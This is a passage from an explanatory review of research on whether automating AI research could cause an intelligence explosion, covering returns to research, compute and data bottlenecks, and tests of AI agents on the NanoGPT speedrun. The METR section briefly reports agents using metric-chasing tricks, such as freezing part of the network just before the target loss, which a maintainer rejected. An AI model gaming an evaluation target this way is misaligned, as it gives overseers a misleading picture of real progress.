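*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the whole economy. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the two feedbacks together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years.

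*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by the same economists, estimates that if AI took over an equal share of the tasks in every sector, 13% would be enough for explosive growth and 8% would double the long-run growth rate. The 13% is a share of tasks, so it isn't comparable with the 15% a point in the calibration. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly.

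These thresholds are low largely because, in the model, plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and believe that bottlenecks will matter, although AI could offset them by taking over new tasks quickly enough. They also note that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach extreme growth. The 13% figure suggests that the economic loop could be powerful, but its timing depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

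### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a closely related threshold by asking whether a small gain in capability grows or fades over successive generations of AI. The result resembles the reproduction number of an infectious disease:

R_AI = χ × a / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in capability raises later research productivity, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. The fraction of the potential gain that reaches the next model after testing, training and deployment is χ. Small gains grow if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If capability is the logarithm of efficiency, and a, χ and σ are constant, R_AI equals the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition.

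The fraction χ makes it clearer why autonomy and feedback are different. A company can have a high χ even with many people involved, if they check and adopt the AI's ideas efficiently. A fully autonomous system has a low χ if most of its ideas fail when tested.

In this model, spending more money speeds up progress without changing R_AI, so rapid progress is poor evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold. Progress from a loop that has just crossed it may also look ordinary for some time. The delay between generations limits how fast an extra gain can grow. If R_AI is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, the gain can grow by at most half every six months.

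Burtsev simulates several cases in which χ rises as AI improves, while progress gets harder as current methods near their limit. R_AI therefore peaks and then falls. In the table, AGI (broadly human-level AI) arrives halfway to the limit, and superintelligence arrives 80% of the way there.

| Highest value of R_AI | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
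| 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 1.1 | 13 | 12 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the strength of the feedback to produce different patterns, so the dates aren't forecasts. But the comparison shows that nothing dramatic has to happen at the threshold. Feedback that never gets above 0.2 still brings superintelligence 22 years closer, and moving from just above 1 to about 2 also has a large effect.

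The model also covers companies that learn from each other. Suppose three companies each have an R_AI of 0.7 from their own research and gain another 0.2 from each of the other two. Together they reach 1.1, which none would reach alone. A calibration based on one company's staff could miss this feedback between companies, and greater secrecy would weaken it.

### What the laboratories could publish

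AI companies already have most of the missing numbers or could collect them fairly easily. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would like to see for each part of the calculation.

| Quantity | Public evidence | Data they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | Efficiency estimates that get uncertain after 2024; total headcount | Training compute of newer models; yearly research spending on people, experiments and running AI; staff numbers by role and seniority |
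| Response of research effort to capability | Staff surveys; benchmarks of AI research | Spending on running AI for research; the share of technical advances that AI produced; randomised trials of better models |
| Response of capability to efficiency | The slope of the ECI against compute | Efficiency gains measured at several scales; compute used after pretraining |
| Economic loop | Occasional revenue figures | Regular revenue figures; spending on data; how better models affect the cost of raising money |

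Data on spending to run AI for research would be especially useful, because this spending helps determine how fast research effort is growing, and therefore r, and also determines how much a more capable model adds.

Budgets alone wouldn't show how far AI labour can replace experiments. A company could test this by giving teams random amounts of researchers' time and computing power, though that would be expensive. Giving them random amounts of AI labour would cost less. The cheapest option that Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

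Redwood Research wants better surveys too. It asks Anthropic to publish the question behind the fourfold figure and say how long staff spent answering it. It would also prefer that an outside group run the survey and question employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, rather than a representative sample. Burtsev's model requires two further measurements that company surveys rarely cover: how many AI-generated improvements make it into the next model and how long they take to get there.

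## How steeply do returns to AI research diminish?

Every forecast so far depends on r, the return to research effort. Chan and colleagues take r to be about 1.4 and predict a tenfold acceleration, while Cunningham and colleagues take it to be about 1 and find a loop that falls short of the threshold. Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it from a field's history by comparing how fast its methods improved with how fast the research behind them grew. Most published estimates are above 1, but the choice of what to count as research can matter more than the reported statistical uncertainty.

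### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simplest method, which Cunningham and colleagues used, divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* and show that it can give very inaccurate estimates when efficiency and research effort don't both grow exponentially.

Their example is Stockfish, an open-source chess program with an unusually complete history. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so the naive method gives an r of 2.4. When they instead fitted Jones's law to 255 data points, they got an r of 0.83.

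The naive figure is too high because it attributes to growth in testing some gains that a constant amount of testing would also have produced. Under Jones's law, efficiency keeps rising even if research effort stays constant. The naive method would then divide by zero and make r infinite. According to the fitted equation, 23% growth in testing could sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency in the long run.

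The standard error of 0.15 implies a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12, with about an 88% chance that r is below 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than its others because its data are the best, and calls it weak evidence against an intelligence explosion. The evidence is weak partly because chess programs may not resemble language models. The input is also closer to experimental compute than to labour. Developers may also have run more tests when improvements looked likely, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this.

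### Estimates for AI

Most fields have no such record. Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over several years for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and two older kinds of software. They counted the distinct authors who published on each subject and started from a deliberately vague assumption, a 90% chance that r was between 0.03 and 37.5. They used the observed growth to narrow that range, but with one observation per field, nobody can check whether Jones's law fits.

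In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the input. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The table also includes Tadepalli's estimate, which compares efficiency with staff numbers at the leading companies.

| Estimate | Research input | What became more efficient | Central r | Interval | Chance that r is below 1 |
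|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Tests of changes | Computing time for a given strength | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 88% |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Authors | Training compute | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 10–15% |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Authors | Experience needed to learn | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 20% |
| Erdil and colleagues, logic solvers | Authors | Solving problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Under 5% |
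| Erdil and colleagues, linear programming | Authors | Solving problems | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 45% |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Papers | Training compute | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 24% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | Training compute | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3% |
| Tadepalli, language models | Staff | Mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 44% |

The intervals for chess and Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and the others are 90% intervals. The figures in the last column, except Tadepalli's, are rough calculations from the published ranges.

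Taken alone, the papers-based estimate for language models would almost settle the matter, with only about a 3% chance that r is below 1. But Ho and Whitfill also tried a second measure of research, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. In continuous growth rates, where 1.1 means tripling in a year, the company's spending on compute grew at 1.3 and its staff at 0.85, while efficiency grew at 1.1. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, their estimate of its share of research spending. Therefore

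r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The same authors, studying the same technology, thus get an r of 1.89 with one measure of research and 0.96 with another. The second estimate falls outside the 90% interval around the first. Such intervals show how uncertain r would be if the researchers had chosen the right inputs and equation. Here, the choice of inputs moves r across the threshold.

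### Whose research counts?

It is hard to say whose work produced an improvement. The number of people writing chess programs may grow much faster than the number working on game-playing software in general, and either count can be defended. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity, but gave up because they didn't know how to add up the research behind it, which included electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

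Language models have the same problem. They rely on residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, an idea that owes much to work on computer vision. OpenAI also draws on academic research. Ho and Whitfill think academia's staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies. If so, including academia would lower the measured growth of research inputs and raise r.

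Even when research and progress are closely correlated, the data may be of little use for estimating how steeply returns diminish. In Bloom and colleagues' data for the US economy, the number of researchers and the level of productivity both rose so steadily that their correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They could not rule out, at the usual standards of significance, that the number of researchers had no effect.

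The same difficulty affects AI. For computer vision, their 90% intervals run from 0.3 to 6.0 for λ and from 0.2 to 4.1 for β. The ratio r is estimated much more precisely than either exponent. This is a problem for forecasts such as Chan and colleagues', because the speed of an explosion depends on λ − β. The data could support an r of 1.4 and still give almost no indication of whether a tenfold acceleration would take one year or ten.

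### Gains that computing power may have produced

Research staff have had more computing power every year. Estimates based on papers or authors don't include this compute, so they may attribute to people discoveries that depended on larger experiments. In the calculation for OpenAI, compute accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in research input. Leaving it out and dividing by the growth in staff alone would raise r from 0.96 to 1.29.

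Researchers who get a larger cluster can also find methods that nobody could have tested before, including some easy ones. If hardware stayed fixed, they would eventually run out of these newly testable methods. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate of r for this reason. Epoch AI measured a doubling in the efficiency of image recognition every nine months, but OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it tracked the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Using the slower figure would reduce the estimate for computer vision from 1.44 to 0.81.

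Epoch AI raises a broader version of this concern. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which would make sense if better hardware let people explore more complex algorithms. Epoch concluded in 2024 that the data were consistent with a software explosion but not strong evidence for one.

### Halve the efficiency growth and r halves too

Errors in measuring output matter as much. In the naive method, r is proportional to the measured growth rate of efficiency, so halving that rate halves r. Half the rate of threefold annual growth is growth by the square root of three, or 1.73-fold, a year. The table applies Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI's inputs to several rates of efficiency growth.

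| Yearly growth in efficiency | Continuous rate | r, counting staff and compute | r, counting staff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 1.73× | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 3× | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| 6× | 1.79 | 1.56 | 2.11 |
| 10× | 2.30 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

People have seriously proposed every rate in this range. The lowest covers only changes to the core learning algorithm, and the highest is Anson Ho's 2026 guess for training as a whole. Two analyses put the fall in the arithmetic needed to train a model like GPT-2 at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year, close to the rate in the second row.

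Tadepalli's estimate shows how much this uncertainty matters. His main source is the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the price drop implies that efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year. Pooling this estimate with three for training efficiency lowers the figure to 2.5-fold. Staff grew almost as fast, at nearly 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07. However, the prices cover April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures start in late 2022.

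An explosion in his model also requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove only 24%.

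All these methods also use an average growth rate and usually assume that it stayed constant. Ho and Whitfill suspect that reasoning models may have sped up algorithmic progress. If so, dividing average growth rates could give misleading estimates for language models, as it did for chess.

Even a perfect estimate of r might not predict what a vast AI workforce could do. Jones's law sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so under it a large enough workforce would finish years of work in minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current quality of software limits how much extra researchers can add. His equation is more realistic but harder to fit to data.

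### The NanoGPT record

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, avoids some of these problems. Every contestant uses the same eight chips, so nobody can win by using more hardware, and output is measured by training time. METR (2026) classified 77 successive records, set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the records amount to a 31-fold speed-up.

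Most of that speedup came from borrowed ideas. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ones they adapted made it a further 3.0 times as fast, and ones they invented a further 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, the optimiser Muon, compared with a third of the later records.

The costs show how much borrowing techniques can distort an estimate of r. METR's July 2026 study of the contest found that a 1% improvement cost about $200 of the contestants' time early on, compared with about $2,500 since early 2025. The early improvements cost less because other people had already done most of the work. METR roughly estimates that inventing a technique took about eight times as many hours per 1% improvement as importing one.

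After that jump, the cost of another 1% did not clearly rise, even as training time fell by about half, from three minutes to one and a half. If λ is 1, as METR assumes, the cost would have doubled with an r of 1 and quadrupled with an r of 0.5. A flat cost means that β is close to zero and r is very high.

METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and it has little data on effort. Its interviews covered only six records, and it used an AI model's guesses for the hours spent on the others. For those six, the model's guesses matched the interview figures poorly. One contestant remembered spending 40 hours on a change that the model estimated took about seven.

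The result also depends on when we start counting research effort. Contestants had done about $50,000 worth of work by the 19th record and about $250,000 by April 2026, and training became 2.3 times as fast over that period. If efficiency rises as cumulative effort to the power r, as Jones's law implies in the long run when λ is 1, then r is about 0.5. But if the research behind the borrowed ideas was worth another $1 million, total effort grew by only 19%, and r is nearly 5. An unknown amount of earlier work can therefore move r from well below the threshold to far above it, even in a public contest with a record of every successful change.

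The contest can't show how well its lessons apply to frontier models, which are thousands of times larger. Muon carried over, but many smaller tricks may not. Still, the flat cost is a reason to doubt that ideas must quickly get harder to find, at least while a project has plenty of room for improvement.

### What agents achieve for the same money

All the estimates of r in the table come from research that people did, mostly without much help from AI. A workforce of AI agents might face steeper diminishing returns. METR's July study tests this by having six AI models try to beat a NanoGPT record. It uses what METR calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

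METR reran the agents' solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that were fast only by luck. After the reruns, two of the six models had achieved nothing, and the other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300.

The best agent achieved a 1.5% improvement with a $10,000 budget, which would buy 4% at the human rate. The newer agents' improvement grew roughly with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of the budget added a similar amount, whereas for people each 1% cost about the same. Returns to agents therefore diminished much faster than returns to people in this test, so an r based on human research would overstate what more copies of these agents could do.

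The size of the horizon depends heavily on what human work costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the two models' changes. He described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, but rejected tricks such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target loss.

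Some of the poor value may come from the set-up, since experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most agents' costs. But Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) also describes agents that used a great deal of computing power to get results. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 used about 14,000 chip-hours to make about 10,000 training runs on a version of the contest that limits changes mainly to the optimiser and its settings. Opus beat the human record, cutting the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. Even at $2 per chip-hour, that 2% improvement would have cost $28,000, although the company was using chips that would otherwise have been idle.

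METR expects that agents' returns will eventually diminish no faster than people's. The two cost curves may then no longer cross, which would make the expenditure horizon meaningless. If that happened across frontier AI research, it would count as full automation by many definitions. Researchers could then estimate r for AI labour directly by measuring how the cost of each further 1% improvement changes as agents work on the same algorithm.

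### The experiments that Ho and Whitfill propose

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already got most of what they can from historical data and theory. They propose experiments instead, starting with one to measure how much software progress comes from better training data. An experimenter could train old and new algorithms on both old and new data and compare the four results, whereas historical studies are limited to the combinations companies happened to use. If data explains most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely. They add that AI might also improve the data, for example by filtering it or writing more varied problems.

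Another experiment would give researchers computing budgets of random sizes and compare what they discover. Randomisation matters because companies may otherwise give their best researchers the most chips. If teams with small budgets found nearly as many improvements, growth in computing power would explain less of past progress, and estimates that count only researchers would be more believable.

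Ho and Whitfill would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. This test is the hardest to do properly, because checking a method at frontier scale takes as much computing power as training a frontier model, which only a few companies could afford. Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate, and they see some use in historical questions that are cheaper to study, such as whether most advances come from the companies with the most computing power or from the same few people wherever they work.

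## Does better research still need more computing power and data?

Most estimates of r come from a period in which research labour and computing power grew together. If AI did the research on fixed hardware, labour could grow a thousandfold while the computing power for experiments stayed the same. Whether progress accelerated would then depend on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Even if it can, the best new methods may help only in larger training runs, and models may run short of good data to learn from. Several of the models described so far omit some of these limits. Tadepalli's simulations, for example, give a 49% chance of an explosion, but they assume that no shortage of compute holds back experiments or training.

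### How far labour can replace experiments

Economists often describe how one input replaces another with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Here it combines computing power for experiments (K) and research labour (L) into research effort:

R = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters at the starting point, and ρ sets how easily labour replaces it. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is above zero, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any lack of compute. If ρ is below zero, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so the scarcer one limits research.

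Suppose K and L both start at 1, and labour then grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches w^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, this limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, so even unlimited labour speeds up research less than sixfold. With ρ = −1, unlimited labour can only double the speed.

| ρ | σ | 10× the labour | 1,000× the labour | Unlimited labour |
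|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 32× | No limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

These figures assume that λ = 1, and duplicated work would lower them. With ten times the labour, the rows differ so little that a company would struggle to tell whether there is a hard cap. Anthropic's estimate that a 40-fold uplift is needed to double the pace of progress would fit a ρ of about −1. The cap also depends on the weights, and with ρ = −0.4 it is 2.8 if compute has two-thirds of the weight and 16 if compute has one-third.

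After a sixfold speed-up, progress would slow again, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed at its cap. Suppose that r and λ are both 1, that efficiency was on course to triple in a year, and that research effort suddenly rises 5.7-fold. Efficiency then rises about sevenfold in the first year, which is 1.8 years of progress at the old pace. In the second year it doesn't quite double.

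If ρ is zero, the equation becomes K^w × L^(1−w), the form Redwood Research used. There is then no limit to how much adding labour can help, but each increase helps less, and progress accelerates on fixed hardware only if r × (1 − w) is above 1. Ho and Whitfill put w at about two-thirds, so r would have to be above 3, but their central estimates of r for AI go no higher than 1.9.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

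Until recently, people who made this argument had to use values of ρ from other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution at AI companies. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024.

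They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they want to do. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute easily replaces labour, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. The model gives

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

If compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee would rise about threefold with σ = 0.5 and tenfold with σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which implies a 380-fold rise. On that estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and an r above 1 would be enough for an explosion.

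Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, so that each experiment takes more compute as those runs grow. They replaced K with the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. (If researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many, but this doesn't change the estimate of σ as long as the factor stays constant.) The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

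In Whitfill and Wu's model, when σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers could then set one off without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and puts almost the same quantity on both sides of the regression that gave −0.10. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments.

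The σ estimate of 2.58 rests on somewhat better data. But if raw compute were the right input, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, and it changed it greatly. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

### Better and cheaper experiments

Tom Davidson responds to the economists' argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He calculates that with ρ = −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. He doubts that the formula holds at such extremes, because it underestimates how much better and faster experiments could get. Good researchers get more out of each experiment than poor ones, for example by choosing more informative tests and catching bugs before a run starts. The formula counts labour but doesn't capture such improvements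 beyond the range it was fitted to.

Past growth in compute and research effort is another reason to doubt that ρ is strongly negative. By rough estimates, the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while the human effort going into frontier research has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two inputs matter equally today and ρ is −0.4, compute must have been such a severe bottleneck in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1%, which is hard to believe.

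Economists who expect a bottleneck can reply that experiments have grown larger along with the models. In 2012, researchers could train a leading image-recognition model on two graphics cards. If a useful experiment now takes thousands of chips, the number of useful experiments has risen much less than compute, so labour and experiments could still be strong complements.

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and, for a model of a given ability, twice as many experiments. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the threshold returns to r = 1. This holds only while the company experiments on models of the same ability. If it uses every gain to train a more capable model, and has to experiment on models that capable, each experiment needs as much computing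 power as before. The company could avoid this for a while by making existing models more efficient instead of building better ones. The software for running AI researchers might also improve faster than the software for experiments. If the inputs are complements, the slower improvement would then limit the growth of research effort.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 2.58 leaves out this effect. If efficiency has doubled every eight months, compute has become cheaper even faster than rental prices suggest, and the estimate of σ falls to about 0.89, which makes the inputs just barely complements. With equal weights, the cap on research speed would be about 270-fold, which is too high to matter for a forecast of the next few years.

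So a lot depends on how large an experiment has to be. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says a key question is whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho adds that other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. For example, training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, though both became very important later.

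### Methods that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch to the Transformer itself, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlapped. Even with generous allowances for improvements that the experiments left out, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold.

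Two changes mattered much more in large training runs than in small ones. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolate that it would need 77 times less at the scale of the leading models in 2017.

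We would expect the gap to grow like this if the designs have different exponents in the scaling law. Suppose the old design has an α of 0.08 and the new one an α of 0.10. To match a model of the new design trained with compute C, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.08), or C^1.25. The new design therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor that grows as C^0.25. Each 10,000-fold increase in compute makes this factor ten times larger, even if nobody invents anything new.

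In the other change, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Following Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice wasted almost no compute at the scales they had studied, but the waste grew with the compute budget. The table shows how the gains add up at 2023 levels of compute.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Larger at scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | Yes |
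| Correct balance of model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | Little or not at all |
| Together | about 3,360× | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, many smaller innovations or errors in their exponents.

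Cunningham and colleagues summarise the results as efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale and 1.5 times a year at small scale. Over 11 years, those rates compound to about 24,000-fold and 86-fold. The 3,360-fold total equals 2.1 times a year. Measured efficiency growth therefore combines gains from new ideas with the larger gains that old ideas bring at greater scale. In an extreme example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, becomes 63% more efficient a year compared with LSTMs. The same models show no efficiency growth compared with ordinary Transformers, because their advantage stays at twofold.

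This matters for r because the simplest method of estimating r makes it proportional to efficiency growth. Replacing growth of 2.5 times a year with 1.5 reduces r by more than half, so Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate would fall from 1.89 to about 0.84. Forethought published much of the case for an explosion, but its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that fixed training compute might halve r, and says this "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

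Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reaches a similar figure from an earlier version of the study. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew along its actual path, but only every 13 months with compute held at 10^18 operations. The Transformer accounts for nearly all of the gain at fixed compute, and without it the 13-month doubling time would be far longer.

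The evidence has serious weaknesses. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the conclusions about frontier models depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25% either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains, but the exact totals are sensitive to that difference.

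Other errors make progress look less dependent on scale than it is. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts as a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains in larger runs, and in both the gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues' study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Those models are trained by rewarding them when they solve a problem, which works only once a model can solve some problems already. That suggests the method depends on scale, but nobody has measured how much.

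### Better algorithms on the same chips

Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show what scale-dependent progress could do to an explosion. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. Their extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until the company gets more hardware. The numbers below are in arbitrary units.

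| Algorithms (A) | Capability with T = 100 | Capability with T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T = 100, many AI researchers could improve the algorithms (A) from 100 to 10,000 without making the models any better. The improvements would still help once hardware grew, because when A is larger than T, capability rises with the square of training compute. A tenfold increase in hardware would then make the models 100 times as capable instead of 10 times. Progress would stall while hardware stayed fixed and jump when new chips arrived.

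Cunningham and colleagues also raise the strongest objection to their own model. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute, or for methods that need far more compute than anyone had, which they couldn't have tested. AI systems doing research on fixed hardware would have different incentives, and might find methods that make ever better use of small runs, as university groups already try to do. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change.

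The NanoGPT speedrun offers some support for that reply, because its contestants sped up training 31-fold on fixed hardware. But much of the speed-up came from borrowed techniques, and some of the people who developed those techniques had access to far more compute. The contest shows that a small training run can be improved a great deal, but not that a closed group could have found all the improvements by itself.

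Discovery may be the harder problem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests two reasons why researchers didn't correct the balance between model size and data until 2022: the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it required many expensive runs. Researchers can easily miss a method that looks useless in every experiment they can afford. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms add that with enough compute, a better method becomes hard to miss. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM so easily that almost any researcher would notice.

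For the same reason, an explosion might be more likely if it started later. If each increase in compute makes new methods possible, AI researchers who start with training runs of 10^32 operations would have options that don't exist at 10^27. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what they could find, and forecasts based on it could be too high or too low.

Ho thinks scale-dependence makes a software explosion less likely, though he doesn't rule one out. AI researchers might find many small improvements that work at any scale, or a few that scale extremely well, but he asks why nobody has found them already. He puts the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at roughly 15%. Training compute grew little in 2025, and he thinks better data explain that year's progress more easily than scale-dependent methods do.

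### How much of the progress is data?

Forecasters usually measure the effect of compute on AI progress and call everything left over "algorithmic progress". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of this remainder comes from training data that match the tasks people care about. His main example is Qwen3, an open Chinese model from 2025, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 even though their designs and training methods are almost identical. Llama 2's training data were mostly random web pages, whereas Qwen3's included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

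He also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion a year. But he acknowledges that he has little detailed evidence. Like Ho and Whitfill, he proposes testing old and new model designs on old and new data.

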